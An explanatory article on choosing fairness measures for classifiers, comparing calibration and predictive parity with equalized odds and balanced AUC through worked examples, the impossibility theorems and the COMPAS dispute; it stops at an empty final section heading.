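# Choosing fairness measures when precision or recall matters most: calibration and predictive parity versus equalized odds and balanced AUC

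## Precision, recall and the fairness measures built on them

A fairness measure for automated decisions is a statistic computed separately for two or more groups of people, such as men and women, and then compared. If the figures match, the system counts as fair by that measure. Verma and Rubin wrote in *Fairness Definitions Explained* (2018) that researchers had proposed more than twenty notions of fairness within a few years. One system can satisfy some of them and fail others.

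Two examples recur in advice on choosing a fairness measure, a court deciding on a death sentence and a lender deciding on a loan. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) use both in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness*. The two decisions differ in which mistake people usually fear most. In the capital case, it is condemning an innocent person, an error that nobody can undo after the execution. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe it as commonly accepted that jailing an innocent person is more serious than letting a guilty one go.

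In lending, the usual concern is rejecting applicants who would have repaid. Makhlouf and colleagues argue that lending to as many deserving applicants as possible (recall) does more for fairness than ensuring that every borrower is deserving (precision). They add in a footnote that the lender's own interest favors precision, because a default can lose far more than a loan earns in interest. The choice between recall and precision in lending therefore depends on whether the applicant's or the lender's concern takes priority.

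Precision matters most when the main worry is wrongly condemning people, and recall when it is overlooking deserving people. Some guides also use this priority to choose a fairness measure.

### One set of counts

This example uses made-up numbers for 100 loan applicants from a single group, each with a score between 0 and 1 that estimates their chance of repaying. Repayment is the positive label, meaning the outcome the system predicts, and is coded as 1; default is coded as 0. The example assumes we know whether refused applicants would have repaid, which no lender knows in practice.

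| Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 18 |

Half of the applicants would repay, so the base rate, the share of the group that truly has the positive label, is 50%. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores at or above a cut-off of 0.5. Sorting the applicants by decision and by true outcome produces a confusion matrix:

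| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 42 true positives (TP) | 18 false positives (FP) | 60 |
| Refused | 8 false negatives (FN) | 32 true negatives (TN) | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of positive predictions that are correct, TP/(TP+FP) (42/60 = 70%). Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of actual positives that the system finds, TP/(TP+FN) (42/50 = 84%). The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly predicts as positive, FP/(FP+TN) (18/50 = 36%).

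Precision divides by the number of people the lender approved, which is a row total in the matrix. Recall and the false positive rate each divide by the number of people who share a true outcome, which is a column total. The same 18 approved defaulters make up 36% of all defaulters (the false positive rate) and 30% of all approved applicants (the false discovery rate, which equals 1 minus precision). These two rates are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the false positive rate as wrong positive predictions out of all positive predictions, which is the false discovery rate in standard usage.

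### Moving the cut-off

With the same 100 applicants, the lender can trade one kind of mistake for the other by changing nothing except the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Approved | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 90% | 36% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 80% | 64% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 70% | 84% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 80 | 60% | 96% | 64% |

At a cutoff of 0.9, nine in ten borrowers repay, but the lender rejects 32 of the 50 applicants who would repay. At 0.3, it lends to 48 of those 50, but 32 of its 80 borrowers default.

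Raising the cut-off can never raise recall, because the number of people who would repay is fixed and a higher cut-off adds no approvals. Precision usually rises, but this depends on the score ranking better risks higher. If only 12 of the 20 applicants at 0.9 would repay, moving the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 would lower precision from 65% to 60%.

### Measures that condition on the prediction

Precision and recall are each measured within one group, and the fairness measures compare them across groups, regardless of how high they are. A classifier with 40% precision in both groups passes a test of equal precision, while one with 95% in one group and 90% in the other fails it.

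In the formulas below, Y is the true outcome, Ŷ the prediction after the cut-off, S the score and A the group. One family of measures compares outcomes across groups among people who received the same prediction. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, classify these measures under sufficiency, which means that once the prediction is known, group membership gives no further information about the outcome. They take the term from *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan published online in 2019 and in print in 2023.

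Calibration belongs to this family. It requires that, in every group, a fraction s of the people with score s have the positive label:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a.

Calibration protects people from a score that overstates or understates their chances because of their group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that without it, people who use the score have an incentive to take group into account. For example, if a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repaying for men and 55% for women, a lender who knows this has a clear incentive to treat a man and a woman with that score differently. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a weaker version, which requires only that the fraction of people with the predicted outcome at each score be the same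 in both groups. Here, calibration means the stricter version, in which that fraction must also equal the score.

Predictive parity requires equal precision at the cut-off in use:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) is the same for every group a.

It protects people who receive a positive prediction from having such predictions be wrong more often for their group than for others. In the capital case, condemned members of one group would be no more likely to be innocent than those of another.

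Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity because the scores may be distributed differently in each group. For example, a second group of 100 applicants might have 10 people at 0.9, 10 at 0.7, 60 at 0.5, 10 at 0.3 and 10 at 0.1, with every score accurate. The base rate is again 50%. At a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves 80 of them and 46 repay, so precision is 57.5%, compared with 70% in the first group. With a calibrated score, precision equals the average score of the people approved, and 60 of the 80 approved applicants in the second group have a score of exactly 0.5.

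Predictive parity can also hold where calibration fails. Makhlouf and colleagues construct a hiring example with eight women and eight men in which precision is 60% for both sexes at a cut-off of 0.6, but 67% for the women and 100% for the men at 0.75. A finding of predictive parity therefore applies only to the cut-off tested, and it may no longer hold if lending policy changes.

"Predictive parity" here means equal PPV only, though some sources define it differently. Barr and colleagues use it for equal PPV together with equal negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative predictions that are correct, TN/(TN+FN). Ruf and Detyniecki call that pair "conditional use accuracy equality" and keep "predictive parity" for PPV alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the term to something closer to calibration, where people with the same score must be equally likely to have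 the outcome.

Whether a classifier satisfies predictive parity can depend on which definition is used. Verma and Rubin trained a standard statistical classifier on records of 1,000 German loan applicants, with good credit as the positive label, and compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women. Precision was 73% for men and 74% for women, which they accept as equal, but NPV was 49% for men and 63% for women. The classifier therefore meets the narrow definition, which requires only equal precision, but not the wide one, which also requires equal NPV.

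### Measures that condition on the true outcome

The other family is called separation. It requires that, among people with the same true outcome, the prediction does not depend on the group.

Equalized odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires both column rates of the confusion matrix, recall and the false positive rate, to be equal across groups:

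P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group a, for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Equalized odds protects people with the same true outcome from a higher risk of error because of their group. For example, innocent defendants would face the same chance of a guilty verdict whatever their race, and guilty defendants would have the same chance of an acquittal.

In the same paper, Hardt and colleagues propose equal opportunity, a relaxation of equalized odds. It keeps the condition for y = 1 and drops the one for y = 0, so only recall, TP/(TP+FN), must match across groups. People whose true label is positive are then missed at the same rate in each group. In lending, people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group, but approval rates for people who would default can differ between groups.

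Equal opportunity can hold even when false positives differ greatly between groups. In an extreme hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues, the system recommends 94 unqualified men and no unqualified women, yet it satisfies equal opportunity because it recommends half of the qualified candidates of each sex. The gap is smaller in Verma and Rubin's credit classifier. Its recall was 86% for both men and women, so it satisfied equal opportunity. But it gave a good rating to 70% of the men with bad credit and 55% of the women with bad credit, so it failed equalized odds.

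A score can also satisfy equalized odds, if its distribution among people with a given outcome is the same in every group. Hardt and colleagues note that every cut-off applied to such a score satisfies equalized odds too. Calibration does not guarantee equal precision across groups at every cut-off, as the second group of applicants showed.

Balanced AUC sets the cut-off aside. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen true negative, with ties counting as half:

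AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀),

where S₁ is the score of a random person with Y = 1 and S₀ that of a random person with Y = 0, both from the same group. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves, and the area beneath it, the form in which Barr and colleagues give the measure, is the same number. Balanced AUC requires this number to be equal across groups. It protects a group from a score that sorts its members less well than it sorts others. In the lending example the AUC is 0.82 for the first group and 0.70 for the second, where 60 people share one score and the lender cannot tell them apart.

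AUC also conditions on the outcome, since it compares people whose true outcomes are known. A score that satisfies equalized odds therefore has equal AUCs across groups, but equal AUCs do not guarantee equalized odds. For example, if the second group is a copy of the first with every score lowered by 0.1, the ranking is unchanged and the AUC stays at 0.82, but recall at a cut-off of 0.5 falls from 84% to 64%.

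Recent studies test for equal recall and equal error rates more often than for predictive parity, calibration or balanced AUC. Barr and colleagues reviewed 21 studies from January 2023 to early March 2024 that measured a model's fairness. Eleven used equal opportunity, eight used equalized odds, three used predictive parity, two used calibration and two used balanced AUC.

### Positive does not mean good

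"Positive" in these formulas means only "coded as 1". Makhlouf and colleagues observe that a positive outcome may be desirable, as in hiring, or undesirable, as in firing. Chouldechova codes reoffending as 1, and Ruf and Detyniecki code insurance fraud as 1. Hardt and colleagues give "default on loan" as an example of the outcome early in their paper and "not defaulting on a loan" a little later. A high score for an undesirable outcome may also bring help instead of a penalty, as with a risk assessment Chouldechova mentions in the US federal courts, which is meant to direct efforts at reducing risk.

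Precision and recall depend on which outcome is coded as positive. If default is the positive label for the first 100 applicants, with the cut-off still at 0.5 and every decision unchanged, the lender predicts 40 defaults and is right about 32 of them, so precision rises from 70% to 80%. The lender identifies 32 of the 50 defaulters, so recall falls from 84% to 64%.

Switching which outcome is labelled positive does not affect calibration, equalized odds or balanced AUC, as long as the score also flips from s to 1 − s, because these measures treat both outcomes alike. It changes predictive parity and equal opportunity. Predictive parity then requires groups to have equal values of what used to be NPV, and equal opportunity requires equal recall for people who default. Verma and Rubin's classifier passes both tests with good credit as the positive label. With bad credit as the positive label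 and the same decisions, it would fail both, with precision of 49% for men and 63% for women, and recall of 30% for men and 45% for women.

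## Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ

When two groups have different base rates, a system that makes mistakes cannot normally satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds. This is because a group's base rate, precision, recall and false positive rate all come from the same four counts in the confusion matrix, and any three of them determine the fourth.

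### The identity

Chouldechova expresses this as an equation. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people are truly positive and (1 − p)N are truly negative.

1. The system finds a share TPR (recall) of the true positives, so TP = TPR × p × N.
2. It wrongly flags a share FPR of the true negatives, so FP = FPR × (1 − p) × N.
3. By the definition of precision, each correct positive prediction comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Hence FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
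4. Putting the first two expressions into the third and dividing by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For the 100 loan applicants, the base rate is 50%, precision is 70% and recall is 84%, so the right-hand side is 1 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.84 = 0.36. This matches the share of defaulters who were approved, 18 out of 50.

The term p/(1 − p) is the odds form of the base rate, the number of actual positives for each actual negative. It equals 1 at a base rate of 50% and 0.25 at 20%. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have these base rates, and the system has 80% precision and 80% recall in both. In the first group, it correctly flags 400 of the 500 actual positives and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 actual negatives, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second, it correctly flags 160 of the 200 actual positives and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 actual negatives, a false positive rate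 of 5%.

So equal precision and equal recall can hold together, but the false positive rates must then differ by the ratio of the two groups' base-rate odds (here a factor of four). Predictive parity is therefore compatible with equal opportunity, which requires only equal recall, but conflicts with equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. Conversely, if recall and the false positive rate match across groups, precision is higher in the group with the higher base rate.

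### What the theorems prove, and their exceptions

Chouldechova's result follows directly from the equation. If precision is the same in two groups and the base rates differ, recall and the false positive rate cannot both be the same. The algebra leaves one exception of interest, perfect precision. If no positive prediction is ever wrong, the false positive rate is zero in both groups whatever their base rates, and recall can match too. A court that never condemned an innocent person would escape the conflict in this way, even if it acquitted many guilty ones. (The equation also permits a useless classifier that finds no true positives at all.)

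Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. They ask for three things:

- calibration within each group;
- "balance for the positive class", meaning that true positives have the same average score in both groups;
- "balance for the negative class", the same condition for true negatives.

Equalized odds for a score requires the whole distribution of scores to match across groups among people with the same outcome, which is stricter than the balance conditions. The theorem therefore also rules out satisfying both calibration and equalized odds for the score.

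The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of true positives, because among people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% are positive. Let y be the average score of the true positives and x that of the true negatives. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1, so every actual negative has a score of 0 and every actual positive has a score of 1.

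In the first group of loan applicants, people who would repay have an average score of 0.66, and people who would default have an average of 0.34. If a calibrated group with a base rate of 20% had the same average for people who would repay, its average for people who would default would have to be 0.085.

The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, the three conditions can hold together, but they may not. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a score that is the same for everyone. It is calibrated and balanced, but a decision-maker cannot use it to tell individuals apart. The two groups of loan applicants both have a base rate of 50% and accurate scores, yet at a cut-off of 0.5 they differ in precision, recall (84% and 92%) and false positive rate (36% and 68%).

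Perfect precision does not resolve the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, because calibration also covers people with low scores. Suppose a classifier makes no false positives and finds half of the actual positives in each of two groups, with base rates of 50% and 20%. It satisfies predictive parity and equalized odds. But 67% of negative predictions are correct in the first group and 89% in the second, so a negative prediction does not mean the same thing in both.

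Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, the data must come close to allowing perfect prediction or having equal base rates. Tolerating small deviations from the conditions therefore does not remove the conflict, though the theorem alone does not determine how large the gap must be in a particular case. Both versions apply to any scores, including those people assign by judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues take no position on which condition to give up.

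### Two groups and three rules

A constructed example shows the size of the gaps. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, raw scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1, centered at 0 for people whose actual outcome is negative and at 1.683 for those whose actual outcome is positive. The AUC is 0.883 in both groups, so the score ranks people equally well in each.

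The raw score is not a probability, but Bayes' rule turns it into one. At a raw score of x, the odds of being a true positive are

p/(1 − p) × exp(1.683x − 1.416).

The exponential equals 1 at a raw score of 0.84, so a person with that score has a 50% chance in A and a 20% chance in B. Converting every raw score this way gives calibrated scores for each group. The conversion keeps people within a group in the same order, so it doesn't change the group's AUC.

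A's cut-off stays at a raw score of 0.84 throughout. The table shows B's results under three rules, with counts rounded to whole people.

| Group and rule | Cut-off as a probability | Positive predictions | True positives found | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, under every rule | 50% | 500 | 400 of 500 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B, equalized odds | 20% | 320 | 160 of 200 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
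| B, same probability cut-off as A | 50% | 140 | 101 of 200 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| B, predictive parity | 63% | 96 | 77 of 200 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.024 |

Under equalized odds, B has the same recall and false positive rate as A, but half of B's positive predictions are wrong, compared with a fifth of A's. Raising B's precision to A's, as predictive parity requires, means missing 123 of B's 200 actual positives, compared with 100 of A's 500.

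These two rules also treat members of A and B differently when they have the same chance of being positive. Under equalized odds, a member of B with a 30% chance gets a positive prediction, while a member of A with a 45% chance does not. Predictive parity favors A instead, giving a positive prediction to a member of A with a 55% chance but not to a member of B with a 60% chance.

Using one probability cut-off for both groups avoids this, but it satisfies neither predictive parity nor equalized odds. In both groups, everyone with a positive prediction has at least a 50% chance of the outcome. More people in A are well above 50%, so precision is 80% in A and 73% in B. As with the loan applicants, precision differs even though the scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same.

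Calibration and balanced AUC both hold in all three cases, because moving a cut-off changes neither the accuracy of the probabilities nor the ranking. The arithmetic therefore does not force a choice between them, even though the advice is to choose calibration or predictive parity when precision has priority and equalized odds or balanced AUC when recall does. The equalized odds row is also consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues. The decisions in that row have equal error rates, but the calibrated scores behind them remain unbalanced, with true positives in B averaging a lower probability than true positives in A.

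For B to match A's precision and recall of 0.80, the identity requires B's false positive rate to be 0.05. With bell curves of the same shape, the mean score of B's actual positives would have to be 2.49 instead of 1.683, for an AUC of about 0.96. The score would need to rank B's members much better than A's, so balanced AUC would not hold.

A cruder way to equalize precision and recall is to make A's results worse. If the system discarded 52% of A's positive predictions at random, A's precision would stay at 0.80 and its recall would fall to 0.38, matching B under predictive parity. A would lose 208 correct positive predictions, with no gain for B. A's false positive rate would still be four times B's (0.096 versus 0.024).

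### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known real case is COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In May 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with the defendants' later criminal records. Courts there used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

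ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The company labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted medium and high scores as a prediction of reoffending, and took a new arrest within two years as the outcome. Here a positive prediction is bad for the person who receives it. Its counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants give these figures:

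| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Recall | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (1 minus recall) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among people who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have been rated low risk.

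Northpointe answered with a 37-page report, which its *Response to ProPublica* presented as a demonstration of "accuracy equity and predictive parity". Predictive parity meant that a higher-risk rating was correct about equally often for both races, at 63% and 59%. To show accuracy equity, or equal AUC, the company used the curves that plot recall against the false positive rate, which it said were very similar for black and white defendants.

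Independent researchers soon supported both parts of that defence. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalyzed records for 5,278 of the defendants and found an AUC of 0.70 for black and 0.69 for white defendants, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also compared rearrest rates at each risk level:

| Risk level | Black defendants rearrested | White defendants rearrested |
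|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so the strict form of calibration does not apply to them. The tool comes close to meeting a weaker test, which requires black and white defendants with the same score to have the same rearrest rate. The largest gap is at the low level, where black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants with the same rating.

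The similar AUCs do not contradict ProPublica's error rates, though Flores and colleagues thought they contradicted its conclusion. Groups A and B have identical AUCs, but under predictive parity their false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.024. Flores and colleagues reproduced the disparity in their own sample, with false positive rates of 42% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants.

Flores and colleagues also argued that ProPublica tested COMPAS on the wrong population, because the tool was designed for people on probation or parole, not pretrial defendants. They objected to merging medium with high scores as well. However, changing the cut-off does not make the error rates equal. When Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as positive, precision was nearly equal, at 75% for black defendants and 73% for white defendants, while the false positive rates were 14% and 5%. The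 absolute gap in false positive rates shrank from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio grew from about two to about three.

### How much of the gap was unavoidable

ProPublica quoted Northpointe as calling the disparity "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. The identity partly supports this claim. With base rates of 51% and 39% and roughly equal precision, it requires some gap in error rates but does not fix the size of that gap.

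ProPublica's counts make it possible to split the gap into parts. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. By the identity, that ratio is the product of three others:

- 1.63 for the difference in base-rate odds;
- 0.85 for precision, which was slightly higher for black defendants and so narrowed the gap;
- 1.38 for recall, which was 72% for black and 52% for white defendants.

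If precision and recall had both been equal, the false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high for black defendants. The rest of the disparity reflects the tool's higher recall for black defendants at that cut-off. This breakdown is arithmetic and does not show what caused the differences. Moving a cut-off to equalize recall would also have changed precision.

COMPAS rated 59% of black defendants medium or high risk, while 51% of all black defendants were rearrested. For white defendants, the shares were 35% and 39%. ProPublica interpreted this as overprediction for black defendants and underprediction for white defendants. Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of true positives, so recall exceeds precision exactly when a system flags more people than are rearrested. Recall was 72% and precision 63% for black defendants, compared with 52% and 59% for white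 defendants.

In one passage, ProPublica wrongly described the 45% and 23% as the shares of higher-risk defendants whom the tool had misclassified. The 45% is a false positive rate. Of the 1,795 black defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had rated 805 higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not rearrested. These are the false discovery rates, and by that measure the tool was slightly more often wrong about white defendants.

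A similar problem affects the likelihood ratios in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*. A likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false positive rate, and it was 1.61 for black and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with a higher score. Its own precision figures, 59% and 63%, point the other way. Likelihood ratios leave out the base rate, and rearranging the identity puts it back:

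PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR.

This gives about 1.7 correct higher-risk ratings for every wrong one for black defendants (1.06 × 1.61) and about 1.45 for white defendants (0.65 × 2.23). When base rates differ, precision can be equal only if the likelihood ratios differ too. The gap between 1.61 and 2.23 therefore reflects the same conflict and is not separate evidence of bias.

ProPublica also objected that Northpointe had smoothed its curves, which hid differences between the races because the scores take only ten values. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the curves look alike, but it weakens the claim of equal AUC less, since Flores and colleagues found nearly equal AUCs using the ten-point scores themselves.

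The disparity in false positives still matters if courts act on the scores. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which everyone rated high risk receives the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty differs between the groups by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the two penalties were one year apart, then based on ProPublica's figures, black defendants who were not rearrested would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who were not rearrested.

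Chouldechova also tried giving up equal precision. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* (December 2016) reports that she reinterpreted the Broward County scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. Using the identity to combine the white defendants' recall and false positive rate with the black defendants' base rate gives a precision of 70%, close to the reported 69%.

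Barr and colleagues still open their guide to fairness measures with this dispute, and write that several papers refuted the charge of bias. The reanalysis by Flores and colleagues refuted only bias as measured by AUC and by rearrest rates at a given score, and the error rates remained unequal. Unequal error rates count as bias if fairness requires people with the same outcome to face the same risk of error, but not if it requires a prediction to mean the same thing in every group. The figures cannot show which requirement is right.

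ProPublica's figures need correcting because its data included too many reoffenders. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not been rearrested but kept them if they had. Removing the 998 extra reoffenders lowers the overall two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

The false positive rate does not change, because it counts only people who were not rearrested. Barenstein found little change in the false negative rate. Precision, however, depends on the base rate. If recall stayed the same, the identity would give an overall precision of about 52%, instead of the 61% that ProPublica reported. ProPublica's error in choosing which people to keep had little effect on its main evidence, but it inflated the precision figures on which Northpointe relied.

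## The view that the priority should choose the measure

The COMPAS figures cannot show which fairness requirement is right, so the choice needs another basis. In several published guides, users work out which mistake would do more harm in the decision at hand and choose a measure accordingly.

### How the guides state the rule

In 2020 Makhlouf and colleagues drew up 13 criteria for choosing a fairness measure and built a decision diagram from them. At node 22, users decide whether fairness depends more on precision or on recall. Choosing precision typically leads to predictive parity, and choosing recall to equal opportunity. They treat firing employees as a precision case because avoiding wrongful firings matters more for fairness than catching every underperformer. They also list disease prediction and child maltreatment risk under precision, and lending, hiring and recommendation systems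 under recall. In a summary table they recommend calibration for precision and equalized odds for recall, and warn against using either in the opposite case.

Ruf and Detyniecki, researchers at the insurer AXA, base the choice on what a positive prediction does to the person who receives it. Under their decision tree, the Fairness Compass, fairness usually depends on precision if a positive prediction has a punitive effect, and on recall if it brings help that the person would otherwise go without. Their examples are investigating insurance claims for fraud, where precision matters, and approving loans, where recall matters. Precision leads to measures that compare people with the same prediction, such as predictive parity and calibration, while recall leads to measures that compare people with the same true outcome, such as equalized odds.

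A similar distinction appears in the fairness tree of Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing bias that dates from 2018, where users say whether the action they plan is punitive or assistive. The AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that publishes tools for testing AI systems, adapted that tree into three questions:

1. Does fairness mean equal representation, few wrong predictions or many correct ones?
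2. Whose treatment matters most, for example qualified people who miss an opportunity or unqualified people who get one?
3. Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?

The last answer determines whether the denominator is the number of people who received a given prediction or the number who share a true outcome. In the foundation's example, an employer wants qualified candidates to get the job and keeps a human in the decision process, which leads to equal true positive rates, or equal opportunity. If the employer automated the decision, the same concern would lead to equal precision. The denominator therefore depends on the degree of automation, but the foundation does not explain why it should. Its beginners' guide also swaps two definitions, describing the false negative rate as the share of errors among actual negatives and the false positive rate as the share among actual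 positives. A user who followed this wording would compare the wrong error rate.

Barr and colleagues give the broadest version of this view. When precision matters most, as with death sentences, they prefer calibration and predictive parity "because they incorporate the positive predictive value". When recall matters most, as with loan repayment, they prefer balanced AUC, equalized odds and equal balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the true negative rate), because these incorporate the true positive rate.

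The agreement between these guides is weaker support for the rule than it looks, because Barr and colleagues cite Makhlouf and colleagues for this step and the AI Verify Foundation started from Aequitas. Makhlouf and colleagues say they derived the precision-or-recall criterion from the difference between the formulas for predictive parity and equal opportunity, so they wrote it to distinguish two existing measures.

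### The case for the rule

The best argument for the rule is that a fairness measure should track the error that causes the harm. A measure that omits this error can be equal across groups even when one group suffers far more of it.

Suppose a firm employs 100 women and 100 men, and 20 of each are underperforming. A system that selects people to fire picks 16 of the 20 underperformers of each sex, but also 4 women and 24 men who are doing their jobs well. Recall is 80% for both sexes, so equal opportunity holds. Yet a fifth of the fired women and three-fifths of the fired men did not deserve it. Precision is 80% for women and 40% for men, which violates predictive parity. Makhlouf and colleagues therefore say that users must not choose equal opportunity when false positives matter most.

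Predictive parity can miss differences in recall. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for jobs, and 50 of each are qualified. The system recommends 40 qualified and 10 unqualified men, but only 8 qualified and 2 unqualified women. Precision is 80% for both sexes, while recall is 80% for men and 16% for women. Predictive parity would not show someone concerned about overlooked talent that the system misses far more qualified women than men.

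The argument also fits an observation by Makhlouf and colleagues that precision often matters most where a positive prediction leads to the action with more serious consequences. For example, a finding of likely maltreatment can lead to a child being placed in foster care, while a finding of low risk usually leads to no action.

These examples count only against measures that compare a single rate, because a stricter measure in the same family would detect the unfairness in each case. Equalized odds also compares false positive rates, so it would detect the unfair firings, which affected 5% of well-performing women and 30% of well-performing men. Requiring equal negative predictive value (NPV) as well as equal precision would detect the unfair hiring, because 80% of the rejections of men were correct, compared with 53% of the rejections of women. The argument therefore rules out using predictive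 parity alone or equal opportunity alone in certain cases, but it gives no reason to prefer one family over the other.

### The order of questions

In the flowchart by Barr and colleagues, precision or recall is one of the last questions. Their descriptions of the steps and their worked examples give this order:

1. Is the user assessing the data or the predictions? For data, they recommend causal measures, which model how group membership affects the other variables.
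2. Does the model sort people into classes or predict a quantity such as a price? Group measures suit classes.
3. Could the data be biased? If not, users can compare similar individuals instead of groups.
4. Does a law or policy require equity between groups? If so, users compare selection rates.
5. Does the model produce scores or yes-or-no predictions?
6. For yes-or-no predictions, is the cut-off fixed? If it moves, as when interest rates change who can get a mortgage, users should switch to scores.
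7. Are base rates equal? If they differ substantially without an apparent cause, users should again switch to scores.
8. Does precision or recall matter more?

By the last step, the flowchart has separated the measures that conflict. Users with unequal base rates are working with scores, so they choose calibration if precision matters most and balanced AUC if recall does. Only users with yes-or-no predictions and equal base rates can choose predictive parity or equalized odds.

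Barr and colleagues justify the switch to scores with an example from Grant (2023). Professional thieves have a 90% chance of reoffending, and amateurs a 10% chance. One group contains 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other contains 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. The system rates every professional high risk and every amateur low risk. The false positive rate is 53% in the first group and 1% in the second, and the false negative rates are 1% and 53%.

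Barr and colleagues conclude from this that confusion-matrix measures do not work when base rates differ. But the example counts only against measures of error rates. In both groups, 90% of high-risk ratings and 90% of low-risk ratings are correct, so predictive parity holds, even as Barr and colleagues define it, which requires equal NPV as well as equal precision.

Calibration and balanced AUC, the two score-based measures, do not conflict, and the thieves' scores can satisfy both. If professionals score 0.9 and amateurs score 0.1, the scores are calibrated in both groups, and the AUC is 0.73 in both because the groups mirror each other. A user who prioritizes precision and one who prioritizes recall would choose different measures, but the system would pass both measures.

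When base rates are equal, the choice matters even less. Let p be the base rate and q the share of people who receive a positive prediction. Every actual positive has received either a correct positive prediction or a wrong negative one, so

p = q × PPV + (1 − q) × (1 − NPV).

If two groups have the same p, PPV and NPV, they must also have the same q, as long as the predictions carry some information. Each cell of the confusion matrix then makes up the same share of both groups, so recall and the false positive rate match too. The reverse also holds, because the base rate, recall and false positive rate determine PPV and NPV. So when base rates are equal, equalized odds and Barr and colleagues' version of predictive parity are the same requirement. At this point in their flowchart, users who answer "precision" and users who answer "recall" can end up running equivalent tests.

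In Ruf and Detyniecki's insurance example, a third of men's claims and a third of women's claims are fraudulent. Once the classifier's "fraudulent" labels and its "legitimate" labels are each as reliable for men as for women, both sexes also have the same recall (67%) and the same true negative rate (83%).

Their own decision tree, the Fairness Compass, handles base rates in the opposite way. Users compare selection rates if they believe that the groups' base rates are equal, or want to treat them as equal because a recorded gap reflects past injustice. They reach the question about precision and recall only if they accept that base rates really differ, as with breast cancer, where 99% of cases occur in women. Predictive parity and equalized odds then conflict unless precision is perfect, so the rule has the most influence here, where choosing one family usually means giving up the other.

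### Where the guides disagree

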